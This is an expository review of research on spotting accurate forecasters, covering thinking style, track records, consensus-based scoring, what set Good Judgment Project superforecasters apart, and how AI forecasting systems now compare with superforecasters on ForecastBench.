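The Good Judgment Project didn't find the same benefit. Forecasters who described themselves as more like a hedgehog than a fox had only slightly larger errors, and the correlation of 0.09 wasn't statistically significant. Atanasov and Himmelstein got 0.08 with a ten-item scale. They treat this as a failure to replicate, and note that popular accounts don't reflect it. David Epstein wrote in *Range* (2019), for example, that the project had looked for the "foxiest" forecasters, but it picked its elite by accuracy alone.

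But the two results don't really conflict. As with numeracy, the stronger correlation (here Tetlock's) is with calibration, and the weaker ones are with overall accuracy. In the Good Judgment Project data, calibration error correlated with overall error at 0.51, and the ten-item scale had a reliability of only 0.31. If fox-like thinking correlates with calibration at 0.35 and helps accuracy in no other way, the expected correlation with accuracy is only about 0.10 (0.35 × 0.51 × √0.31), close to what the project found. The later tournament therefore neither confirms that foxes are better calibrated nor gives much reason to doubt it.

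Tetlock's subjects were also professional experts, some of whom had built careers on one big theory, while most of the tournament volunteers had no such theory to protect. The fox label had also become well known, and Atanasov and Himmelstein warn that questionnaires stop working once people learn which answers make them look good. That would be a serious drawback in hiring, where candidates have a strong reason to present themselves as foxes.

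People's writing may be harder to fake. In Tetlock's research, experts who used more phrases like "however" and "on the other hand" when explaining their forecasts were less overconfident, with a correlation of −0.37. In two more recent sets of forecasts, people whose explanations weighed competing views were more accurate, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. A lab could ask candidates to explain a few of their probabilities and look for this kind of balance, though candidates who knew about the test could easily add such phrases.

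### Intellectual humility

Results were more favorable for a related trait, intellectual humility, in a three-year tournament where 520 participants forecast trends in global welfare, such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide concentrations. According to *Predicting progress*, intellectually humbler participants were consistently more accurate, especially about quantities that fluctuate a lot. They also revised their forecasts more often and gave better-calibrated ranges. Fluid intelligence was of limited use in predicting accuracy, although it was among the best predictors in the geopolitical tournaments.

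The accurate forecasters wrote more about base rates and uncertainty, while the inaccurate ones tended towards general pessimism. Seeing a variety of other people's predictions didn't make participants more accurate. This suggests that merely showing people disagreement may not do much to improve their judgment, though judges in a debate would also see arguments.

The finding about ranges is the most direct evidence that a humble thinking style goes with good calibration in real forecasting, but the link might depend on what people were forecasting. A wide range is usually right for a quantity that swings unpredictably, and humble people may give wide ranges out of habit. On a steady quantity, the same habit would make them underconfident. Judges chosen for humility might likewise be well calibrated on subclaims with unclear evidence but stay too close to 50% on subclaims that the evidence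 settles.

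## Past forecasting accuracy

Questionnaires and reasoning tests measure forecasting skill only indirectly. A recruiter with more time could ask people to make forecasts, wait for the outcomes and keep whoever did best. In the tournaments, a long track record predicted later accuracy better than any trait did. Short records are unreliable because luck affects them so much. Researchers can avoid the wait by comparing each person's forecasts with the crowd's, but this comparison is misleading when the crowd is wrong.

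### Luck, difficulty and timing

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A good forecaster says 70% and an overconfident one says 95%. If the event happens, the overconfident forecaster gets the better (lower) Brier score, 0.0025 against 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale. If it doesn't, the good forecaster scores better, 0.49 against 0.9025. Over many such questions, the good forecaster would average 0.21 and the overconfident one 0.27, but the overconfident forecaster scores better on any single question 70% of the time. The overconfident forecaster is ahead about 15% of the time after ten questions and about 8% of the time after 30.

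Questions also vary in difficulty, and people choose which ones to answer, so researchers use standardized scores. For each question, they subtract the average Brier score of everyone who answered from a person's own score, then divide by the standard deviation. Say a person scores 0.15 on an easy question where the average is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.05, and 0.40 on a hard one where the average is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.20. The standardized scores are +1 and −1, so the person did worse than average on the easy question and better than average on the hard one, even though their raw score was better on the easy one.

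Most questions get easier as the deadline approaches, so a person who waits until the last week to forecast can look more skilled than someone who made a good forecast three months earlier.

Item response models, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, can deal with all of this at once. They also allow for the fact that some questions reveal more about skill than others, just as an exam question that everyone gets right can't tell good students from bad ones. In simplified form, the model that Himmelstein and colleagues used for the Hybrid Forecasting Competition is:

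accuracy of a forecast = usual accuracy on that question with that much time left + (how much skill matters on that question × forecaster's skill) + luck

An item response theory (IRT) model estimates the skill that best fits all of a person's forecasts, which takes a lot of data. *An IRT forecasting model* (2017) found that such estimates correlated highly with Brier scores in the Good Judgment Project, but it used popular questions and very active forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein fitted a similar model to a wider set of the project's questions, where most people had skipped most questions, and its estimates correlated with standardized scores at only 0.30. They suggest that standardized scores may be more practical when people answer only a small share of the questions.

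### How long a record needs to be

If records reflect skill, people who do well on some questions should do well on others. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) randomly split the questions answered by each of 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters, who had worked alone, into two halves. Standardized scores on the two halves correlated at 0.75. At that correlation, a forecaster who does better than the median on one half has about a 77% chance of doing so on the other.

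The Spearman-Brown formula estimates what the correlation would be with longer or shorter records:

new correlation = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the observed correlation and n is the new length divided by the old length. Atanasov and Himmelstein put the average half at 21.5 questions. For records of 10 questions, n is 10/21.5, or 0.465, and the formula gives 0.349/0.599, or about 0.58. For 100 questions it gives about 0.93.

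These figures are probably too optimistic. The average of 43 questions that Atanasov and Himmelstein halved counts only questions on which people revised a forecast. Atanasov and colleagues scored every question a person attempted, 113 on average, so each half had about 56.5. This makes a big difference for short records:

| Questions in each record | Correlation if each half had 21.5 questions | Correlation if each half had 56.5 questions |
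|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

A separate analysis supports the lower figures. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) took pairs of forecasters from the project's third season who had at least 60 questions in common, and compared them on two random sets of 30. The same forecaster did better on both sets 71% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.61, the same as in the last column. The match may be partly luck, since the analysis used only forecasts made by very active people in each question's first week.

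Witkowski and colleagues also estimated how often a 30-question record picks the better forecaster of a pair. If each set is right with probability c, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

0.71 = c² + (1 − c)²

This gives c = 0.82, so even after 30 questions, a recruiter choosing between two people would pick the worse one nearly a fifth of the time.

Forecasting records are less stable from one year to the next than between random halves of one year's questions. The correlation between people's Good Judgment Project rankings was 0.37 for the second and third seasons and 0.44 for the third and fourth. Random halves cover the same months, so someone who was busy or enthusiastic that year would be so in both, and a correct hunch about one country could help on related questions in each. These effects carry over less easily to a new season. The rankings also measured something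 slightly different, because the project gave people the average score on any question they skipped, which pulled less active forecasters towards the middle. A recruiter choosing judges for next year should probably rely more on the season-to-season figures than on the 0.75 for random halves.

In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, Himmelstein and colleagues split the questions by date instead of at random. Standardized scores on the earlier and later halves correlated at 0.36 in the first season and 0.54 in the second. These correlations are lower than 0.75 mostly because people answered fewer questions, on average about 7 per half in the first season and 27 in the second. Starting from 0.75 at 56.5 questions, the Spearman-Brown formula gives expected correlations of 0.27 and 0.59 for those numbers of questions.

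Records are stable partly because of effort. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's analysis, the accuracy of people's last forecast on each question correlated at 0.83 between halves, compared with 0.68 for their first forecast. They think this is because last forecasts depend on how much work each person puts into keeping up to date, which varies little from question to question. Someone who judges a claim once, in one sitting, is more like a forecaster making a first forecast.

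An accuracy record is also a better guide to resolution than to calibration. In the same data, resolution on one half of the questions correlated with accuracy on the other half at 0.57, while calibration error correlated with it at 0.36. A recruiter who cares about calibration should therefore use the same forecasts to calculate it separately. Calibration error was nearly as stable as accuracy, at 0.67.

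### Traits and records compared

Himmelstein and colleagues asked how soon a forecaster's track record becomes more useful than tests for predicting accuracy. At the start of a tournament nobody has a record, so forecasters can only be judged by their traits.

Forecasters' traits and background alone explained 14% of the differences in their accuracy in the first season and 11% in the second. The measures were intelligence, thinking style, political knowledge, overconfidence on the political quiz, age, gender and education. The second season used only two of the first season's four intelligence tests.

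"Explained" has a narrower meaning here than it does for a squared correlation, because it covers only lasting differences between forecasters. The statistical model separates these differences from the effects of the question, the time left and luck. The researchers measured how much the variance of these differences shrank when they added traits to the model. If it fell from 0.100 to 0.086, for example, traits would explain 14% of it. Traits would explain a much smaller share of the variation in single forecasts, where luck matters more.

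Education accounted for nearly half of the 14% among the first season's volunteers. It made no useful contribution in the second season, probably because so few of the paid workers had a degree.

Next, the researchers put the questions in order of when their outcomes became known. After every 10 questions in the first season and every 20 in the second, they added each person's record so far and used it to predict accuracy on questions that resolved later. The record included how many forecasts and questions the person had attempted, as well as how accurate they had been. The models explained the following shares of the lasting differences:

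| Information in the model | Season 1, after 80 questions | Season 2, after 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Traits and background, with no record | 14% | 11% |
| The same, plus a record with standardized scores | 34% | 41% |
| The same, plus a record adjusted for timing | 41% | 48% |
| The same, plus a record scored with an item response model | 57% | 53% |

Past accuracy became a better predictor than traits once about 20 questions had resolved. By then the volunteers had made an average of 36 forecasts each, counting revisions, and the paid workers 9. The difference in forecasts per person also explains why the second season needed more questions. After 80 questions had resolved, the item response model explained only 35% of the differences between the paid workers. They had made about 34 forecasts each by then, and the volunteers about 203.

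Until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made predicted their later accuracy better than their earlier accuracy did. So the early advantage of records over traits came largely from knowing who was putting in effort. Among the paid workers, who all had to make at least five forecasts a session, earlier accuracy was the best predictor in the record from the start.

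The figures of 57% and 53% are somewhat flattering, because the researchers fitted the models to the same later forecasts that they were explaining. In a stricter test, they built models on one set of questions and used them to predict accuracy on another set that the models had never seen. The predictions correlated with people's measured accuracy as follows:

| Information in the model | Season 1 | Season 2 |
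|---|---|---|
| Traits and background | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Record (item response model) | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Records predicted accuracy on new questions about twice as well as traits or better, and adding traits to records didn't improve the predictions. A correlation of 0.55 explains 30% of the variance, well below 53%, partly because luck on the new questions affects measured accuracy. At these correlations, someone in the better half by record has about a 63% chance (first season) or 69% chance (second season) of being in the more accurate half on new questions. For someone in the better half by traits, the chance is about 57% in both seasons.

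Records matter less if the aim is an accurate group rather than accurate individuals. Himmelstein and colleagues averaged everyone's forecasts, giving more weight to people they predicted would do well. In the first season, the crowd's Brier score on the 0-to-2 scale was 0.271 with equal weights, 0.239 with weights based on traits and background, and 0.236 with the best weights that also used records, so nearly all the improvement came without records. In the second season, the corresponding scores were 0.339, 0.331 and 0.325. Records accounted for more of the improvement that season, and weights based on records alone did very slightly better still, at 0.323. Averaging cancels out many individual errors, which leaves less for careful selection to improve.

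They advise starting with tests of numerical reasoning when there is no track record, then switching to past accuracy and signs of effort as outcomes come in.

### Comparing people with the crowd

Some outcomes aren't known for years, but a recruiter may need to assess forecasters within a week. Consensus-based scoring, which Witkowski and colleagues call proxy scoring, uses the crowd's forecast in place of the outcome. A person's score is the squared difference between their probability and the crowd's, so it can be calculated as soon as enough people have answered.

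This can work because of how the Brier score behaves. If an event's true chance is θ and someone says y, then:

expected Brier score = (y − θ)² + θ(1 − θ)

The last part is the same for everyone, so only the distance from the true chance matters. Nobody knows the true chance, but the average of many forecasts is usually closer to it than most individual forecasts. The crowd only has to be unbiased, meaning that its forecasts average 70% over many events with a true chance of 70%, though any one of them may be off.

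Consensus-based scoring also removes a lot of luck. Suppose the crowd gives 75% to the event that the good forecaster put at 70% and the overconfident one at 95%. Their squared distances from the crowd's forecast are 0.0025 and 0.04, so the good forecaster wins whether or not the event happens, instead of losing 70% of the time.

A plain average of forecasts tends to be too cautious, because each person has only part of the evidence. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80% of the time or one that lands tails 80% of the time. Two people each flip it once in private and see heads. Each should then give a 68% chance of heads on the next flip, but someone who knew about both flips would say 76%. The researchers therefore moved the crowd's average further from 50% before using it to score people.

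One test compared consensus-based scores with ordinary scores by checking how often each picked the same winner from a pair of forecasters as a separate set of 30 questions with known outcomes. When calculated from 30 questions, consensus-based scores agreed with that set 65% of the time and ordinary scores 71%. With four questions or fewer, consensus-based scores did slightly better, presumably because they depend less on luck.

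Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, ran an experiment to test this kind of scoring. The main analysis covers 175 people who forecast the same 11 events, such as the 2020 US presidential election, in five rounds. People who stayed closer to the crowd were more accurate on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.66. For a fairer test, the researchers split the events into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways. On average, distance from the crowd in one group correlated with error in the other at 0.44, nearly as well as error in the first group did. In the Good Judgment Project data, which had many more questions, Atanasov and Himmelstein found a correlation of 0.60, or 0.52 using only each person's first forecasts.

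The method seems better at excluding bad forecasters than at finding excellent ones. In *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, a talk about the experiment, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho report that the person with the best consensus-based score in earlier rounds was about as accurate as the average of a much larger random group. The same person came first every time, which could have been chance, so they also picked people at random from the top 50. This still helped, mainly because it avoided people who made large errors, but the forecasts were no better than the whole crowd's.

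Consensus-based scoring fails when most people share a mistake. Suppose a misleading argument persuades nine out of ten people to give a false claim an 80% chance of being true, while the tenth spots the flaw and says 10%. The crowd's average is 73%, so the nine each score about 0.005 and the tenth scores about 0.40. Lower scores are better, so the method ranks the best judge last. If the recruiter knew the claim was false, ordinary scoring would give the nine 0.64 each and the tenth 0.01. Debaters have reason to look for arguments that fool most judges, so consensus-based scores from debates could be worst on the claims where good judges matter most.

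People can also game the method, because someone who knows about the scoring does best by reporting what they expect others to say, which may not be what they believe. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that a group could settle on untruthful answers and still score well, and that the evidence on whether this happens is mixed. They didn't test these incentives, because the Good Judgment Project had told its forecasters it would score them against real outcomes.

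### How the predictors rank

Atanasov and Himmelstein's review collected 89 correlations between forecasting accuracy and possible signs of skill, from 16 papers. The median size of the correlations, whether positive or negative, was 0.23, or 0.20 without the measures based on accuracy itself. Someone in the better half on a typical sign of skill therefore has about a 56% or 57% chance of being in the more accurate half of forecasters.

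It is hard to rank predictors fairly using results from different papers, because some studies had more varied participants or more questions per person. Atanasov and Himmelstein therefore also compared many of the measures in a single set of Good Judgment Project data. The strongest measure of each kind was:

| Kind of measure | Strongest example | Size of correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
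| Past accuracy | Standardized Brier score on other questions | 0.74 |
| Consensus-based | Distance from the crowd on other questions | 0.60 |
| Behavior | Size of forecast revisions on other questions | 0.45 |
| Disposition | Two free tests of numeracy and cognitive reflection | 0.28 |
| Expertise | Political knowledge test | 0.10 |

Some signs that employers commonly rely on did not help identify accurate forecasters. Having an advanced degree and self-rated expertise were almost unrelated to error (correlations of 0.01 and 0.00). Forecasters who described themselves as conscientious were slightly less accurate (a correlation of 0.13 with error).

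Past accuracy has a built-in advantage in this comparison because it comes from the same kind of task, on the same website, as the accuracy it predicts, whereas an intelligence test measures performance on quite different tasks. A forecasting record might lose much of its lead as a predictor of how well people judge arguments.

Atanasov and Himmelstein also combined the measures in one model that dropped any predictor that added too little. Once the model included past accuracy, distance from the crowd and forecasting behavior, it gave no weight to intelligence, open-mindedness, political knowledge or education. But the best measure depends on how soon the questions resolve. For a company tournament with questions that resolve within months, they expect past accuracy to be the most useful measure. For a public tournament on existential risk, where some questions won't resolve for a century,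 they expect it to help little early on and recommend consensus-based scores instead.

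## What set superforecasters apart

At the end of each season, the Good Judgment Project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and invited them to spend the next season in small teams together, where they beat every other group by a wide margin. They were probably more intelligent and better informed than other forecasters, but only moderately. They differed more in how hard they worked, and the project also gave them better teammates. Their probabilities were well calibrated, but so were those of ordinary forecasters who had some training and a team.

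### Keeping the title

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project chose its first superforecasters. In the first season, the project randomly assigned people to 12 conditions. These combined three training options (none or one of two short courses) with four ways of working: alone, alone but able to see others' forecasts, in a team, or in a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. It then took the best five people from each condition and formed five teams of 12. So a third of the first 60 superforecasters had received no training, and only a quarter had worked in a team.

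AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), citing the book *Superforecasting* by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If accuracy were pure luck, only about 2% of them would finish in the top 2% again. Many should still slip back, because anyone who finishes in the top 2% has probably been lucky as well as skilled. Among all forecasters, the report gives a correlation of 0.65 between performance in one year and the next.

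A 70% share is far above chance, but also far above what a correlation of 0.65 would produce. If scores follow a bell curve, that correlation would mean only about 27% of the top 2% finish there again a year later. For 70% to do so, the correlation would have to be about 0.95, and even scores on random halves of the same person's questions correlated at only 0.75. The most likely reason for the high share is that the project moved superforecasters into elite teams just when their scores should have dropped because their good luck was unlikely to repeat. The project may also have let people keep the title without finishing in the top 2% again.

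On a bell curve, the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean. With a correlation of 0.65 between years, the superforecasters should have fallen to about 1.6 the next year, as some of their first-year luck disappeared. Mellers and colleagues found no sign of such a fall in the second season, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues, 2015) reports the same for two years in a row. Skill alone can't explain this, so something must have made the superforecasters better. The project didn't leave a random half of its top performers in ordinary teams, so nobody can say exactly how much the elite teams added.

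### Ability and disposition

The project's ordinary volunteers were already well above average in intelligence. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers and colleagues report that the volunteers solved 8.6 of 12 Raven's matrices on average, compared with 7.1 for first-year students at the University of Toronto. That gap is about 0.6 standard deviations, and the gap with the general public is probably larger.

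These figures leave out the superforecasters, but the correlations in the same paper roughly indicate how far ahead they should have been. If a trait correlates with accuracy at 0.23, people who are 2.4 standard deviations above average in accuracy should be about 0.6 standard deviations above average on the trait (0.23 × 2.4).

| Measure | Size of correlation with accuracy | Expected lead of the top 2% over the average forecaster, in standard deviations |
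|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | 0.23 | 0.6 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | 0.18 and 0.20 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Numeracy | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| Forecasts made per question | 0.49 | 1.2 |

By this estimate, superforecasters would solve about 10 of the 12 matrices, which is a good score but not a rare one. Many ordinary forecasters must have scored equally well.

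Intelligence also seemed to matter less as the tournament went on. Scores on Raven's matrices correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and at 0.10 with accuracy on the last 50. Perhaps practice let people with lower scores catch up.

Attitudes may have played a part. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that better forecasters were competitive, enjoyed puzzles and thought of forecasting as a skill that takes practice. Superforecasters were also more likely to have a secular outlook, which Mellers and colleagues think made them readier to treat beliefs as things to test. These findings describe people who had already succeeded, so choosing people in advance for the same attitudes might not identify the best forecasters.

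### Training and teamwork

The evidence on training and teams is stronger, because the project randomly assigned people to both. The more effective of the two courses took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, average their estimates when they had several, and watch for errors such as overconfidence. In their 2023 review, Mellers and colleagues put the benefit at 6% to 11% better accuracy each year. The benefit lasted a whole season. Atanasov and colleagues estimated that training improved accuracy as much as scoring about 1.5 standard deviations higher in fluid intelligence.

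Teams worked entirely online. Members could share news, explain their forecasts and criticize each other's reasoning, but didn't have to agree on a number. In the first year, people who could see other people's forecasts without discussing them did better than people who worked alone, and people in teams did better still.

The 2014 paper gives average Brier scores for the second year on the 0-to-2 scale, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

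| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks of a question, superforecasters were 0.20 better than untrained people who worked alone. Ordinary people with training and a team closed 0.11 of that gap, or just over half. In the first week after a question opened, they closed only 0.06 of a 0.21 gap. So training and ordinary teamwork help a lot, but they don't explain why superforecasters were so far ahead that early.

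Some of the remaining gap must come from skill they brought with them, and some from working with their teammates. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, a summary of the research, notes that people in the elite teams were more likely than others to share relevant news and to ask their teammates questions. They shared so much that their forecasts were best combined in a different way. The project's statisticians usually moved a crowd's average further from 50% because such averages were too cautious, but Mellers and colleagues found no reason to do this for the superforecaster teams, whose members all had much the same information.

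### Effort and small steps

Superforecasters also worked much harder. In the second year they answered 95 questions on average, compared with 61 for people in regular teams, and made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* compares effort with the other explanations, again among ordinary forecasters. Mellers and colleagues combined several measures to predict each person's accuracy, then calculated the multiple correlation, which is the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy.

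| Information used | Multiple correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Traits (intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness) | 0.31 | 10% |
| Situation (training, teamwork) | 0.34 | 12% |
| Behavior (forecasts per question, time spent deliberating) | 0.54 | 29% |
| Situation and behavior | 0.58 | 34% |
| All three | 0.64 | 41% |

Behavior predicted accuracy much better than traits did. Adding traits to a model that already included behavior and situation explained only about 7 percentage points more of the variance. All the figures would be lower for new people, because the researchers calculated them from the same data they used to fit the models. The comparison may also understate the role of traits a little. More intelligent and knowledgeable people updated their forecasts more often, so some of what looks like effort may begin with ability. The researchers also didn't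 randomly assign people to work harder, and people who are good at something often do more of it.

Earlier research had linked frequent updating to accuracy, and Atanasov and colleagues found that small updates went with accuracy too. Their results suggest that frequent updating is mainly a sign of effort and small updates mainly a sign of skill. People who updated often logged in more and clicked on more news links. Their first forecasts were no better than anyone else's, but their last ones were better. People who made small updates showed no such extra activity. They scored higher on fluid intelligence, and their first forecasts were already good, so they had less to correct.

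Superforecasters updated their forecasts more often and in smaller steps than ordinary forecasters who worked alone. Over the later seasons, 175 superforecasters averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and moved by 11 percentage points at a time, compared with 2.0 forecasts and 20 points for the ordinary forecasters.

Telling people to make smaller changes to their forecasts wouldn't help. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with each change 30% smaller, final accuracy got worse by up to 4%. Most people would have done slightly better with larger changes. Good forecasters make small changes because their last forecast was nearly right, so a bad forecaster who copied the habit would stay wrong for longer.

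None of the four explanations is enough alone. Ability gave superforecasters a moderate initial advantage. Training and teamwork produced large gains for ordinary people too, and effort kept forecasts up to date over months. A recruiter who hires superforecasters to make quick judgments on their own would keep the advantage of ability, and perhaps the benefit of training, but lose much of what teamwork and effort added.

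### Calibration in the tournament

The findings above concern overall accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) measured calibration directly, using 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over three years. A person's confidence in each forecast was the probability they gave to the outcome they thought most likely. On average, people were 65.4% confident and 63.3% correct, so they were overconfident by only about 2 points. That is much better than in most quiz studies, even though the tournament's organizers had deliberately chosen hard questions.

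Training and teamwork each helped, in different ways:

| Condition | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training mostly lowered people's confidence, and teamwork mostly made them right more often. These figures exclude the superforecasters after the first year, so good average calibration didn't depend on selecting the best forecasters.

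An average can hide a mixture of overconfident and underconfident people. In the trained teams, the standard deviation of individual overconfidence was 7.3 points. But each person answered only about 65 questions, so luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points even if everyone were perfectly calibrated. Most people in the trained teams may therefore have been quite close to calibrated. Among untrained people who worked alone, the standard deviation was 9.4 points, which leaves more room for real differences that a recruiter could look for.

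Moore and colleagues can't say why even the untrained people did so well. They suspect that regular feedback helped, and so did knowing that someone would score every forecast. But calibration was good from the start and didn't improve with years of experience. People who rated themselves as more expert on a question weren't noticeably better calibrated on it.

People were overconfident when they claimed certainty. They gave 100% in about 8% of their forecasts, and those forecasts were right only 84% of the time, less often than forecasts at 95%, which were right 90% of the time. This overconfidence was worst soon after a question opened.

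Superforecasters were even better calibrated than trained people in ordinary teams. A rough calculation from the test statistics in the 2014 paper puts their lead at about 1.6 standard deviations for calibration and 0.6 for resolution. The calibration figure is probably too high. Mellers and colleagues measured calibration within narrow bands of probability, such as 57.6% to 62.5%, and when a band contains few forecasts, chance makes even a perfectly calibrated person look miscalibrated. Superforecasters answered more questions, so chance distorted their scores less. Chance also makes resolution look better than it is, especially for people who answered fewer questions, so the resolution figure may be too low.

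Mellers and colleagues concluded that superforecasters owed their accuracy in large part to resolution. The data on updating habits point the same way. Atanasov and colleagues compared ordinary forecasters who made small, frequent changes with those who made large, infrequent ones:

| Updating habit | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent | 0.002 | 0.293 | 0.292 |
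| Large, infrequent | 0.023 | 0.174 | 0.432 |

The Brier scores differ by 0.140, of which calibration accounts for 0.021 and resolution for 0.119. The difference in calibration still matters to anyone who needs to take a probability at face value. On this scale, the two groups' calibration errors correspond to typical gaps of about 3 and 11 percentage points between the stated probability and the truth. But choosing people by their Brier scores will mostly select those who can tell what will happen from what won't, though it will also favor better calibration.

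Superforecasters' small distinctions between probabilities also carried information. In the 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues report that rounding forecasts to seven equally spaced levels worsened average Brier scores by 0.5% for untrained individuals, 3.3% for trained teams and 10.4% for superforecasters. People whose small distinctions were meaningful tended to be accurate, trained and active in the tournament, but they weren't especially numerate or intelligent. Making such distinctions may be a skill that people can learn, and a rating scale with only a few options would not capture them.

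### Bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues proposed the bias, information, noise (BIN) model as another way to divide up accuracy. In this model, forecasters can go wrong by leaning consistently in one direction, missing evidence that matters, or reacting to things unrelated to the outcome.

Suppose half of all questions concern events with an 80% chance of happening, and half concern events with a 40% chance. A forecaster who can't tell the two kinds apart and always says 60% lacks information. One who can tell them apart but always goes 10 points too high, saying 90% and 50%, is biased. A third can also tell them apart but is noisy, going 10 points too high or too low depending on mood or the latest headline, and so says 90% or 70% for the first kind and 50% or 30% for the second.

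On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, the missing information adds 0.04 to the average squared error (0.2²), while the bias and the noise add 0.01 each (0.1²). Bias and noise need different remedies. Averaging the forecasts of ten people whose swings are unrelated removes most of the noise but leaves any bias they share. Noise also damages calibration, so when the noisy person says 90%, the event happens only 80% of the time.

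The researchers used this model to find out why training, teamwork and elite teams had worked. They expected training to reduce bias, since it warned people about overconfidence and similar errors. But in their 2023 review, Mellers and colleagues report that, to their surprise, more than half of the improvement from the three methods came from reduced noise. For the elite teams, they compared superforecasters with regular forecasters in teams.

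The model infers noise from the pattern of forecasts and outcomes, so the exact share depends on its assumptions. If the estimate is roughly right, much of superforecasters' advantage is consistency, which may be easier to get by averaging several people's forecasts. The same model attributed the benefit of averaging almost entirely to reduced noise. A panel of ordinary people might therefore recover a good part of one superforecaster's advantage, provided that they don't all make the same mistake.

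### Beyond geopolitics

Forecasting skill seems to carry over to other tasks, at least to some extent. Atanasov and Himmelstein, citing a 2017 study by Mellers and others, note that accurate forecasters also tend to do well on other quantitative and logical problems. Barbara Mellers, quoted by AI Impacts, said that some superforecasters made the usual errors on puzzles psychologists use to expose biases, but much less often than other people, and that they made better use of base rates. This is encouraging for using superforecasters to judge arguments, but people who score well on reasoning tests would probably do well on such puzzles too, so the result may not reflect anything special about forecasting.

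Comparisons with experts are harder to interpret. The 2019 chapter states that the project's methods made intelligent amateurs 30% more accurate than professional intelligence analysts, even those with classified information. But according to AI Impacts, the analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market within the intelligence community, while the project's official forecasts combined many people's answers by algorithm. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, describes one such algorithm, which gave extra weight to people with good records and test scores and then moved the combined forecast further from 50%. The 30% advantage could therefore be due as much to the algorithm as to the forecasters' skill. The review also mentions a later tournament, CSET Foretell, in which another team's relative Brier score was four times better than the "top forecasters"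 team's.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters with specialists more directly. In 2022 the institute brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, so superforecasters can apparently make up for a lack of specialist knowledge.

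### Superforecasters and AI systems

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms. A program generates the rest from data such as stock prices and economic statistics.

Superforecasters' lead over AI on ForecastBench has shrunk quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters, and the institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) then described a system that searches the news, reconciles several forecasts of the same event and corrects the result for known biases. According to the review *AI forecasting in 2026*, the system scored 0.108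 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on two past rounds of ForecastBench. The outcomes were already known, so its searches could have turned up some of them, though its developers found such leaks in only 1.65% of search results.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found that the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with p-values of about 0.15. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. On questions generated from data, 17 systems were ahead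 in preliminary results.

AI matched the superforecasters sooner than they had expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat their benchmark by 2028. Superforecasters were the most optimistic group in the survey about automated forecasting. AI had drawn level within five months, but their prediction was about AI beating the benchmark, so it may still prove accurate.

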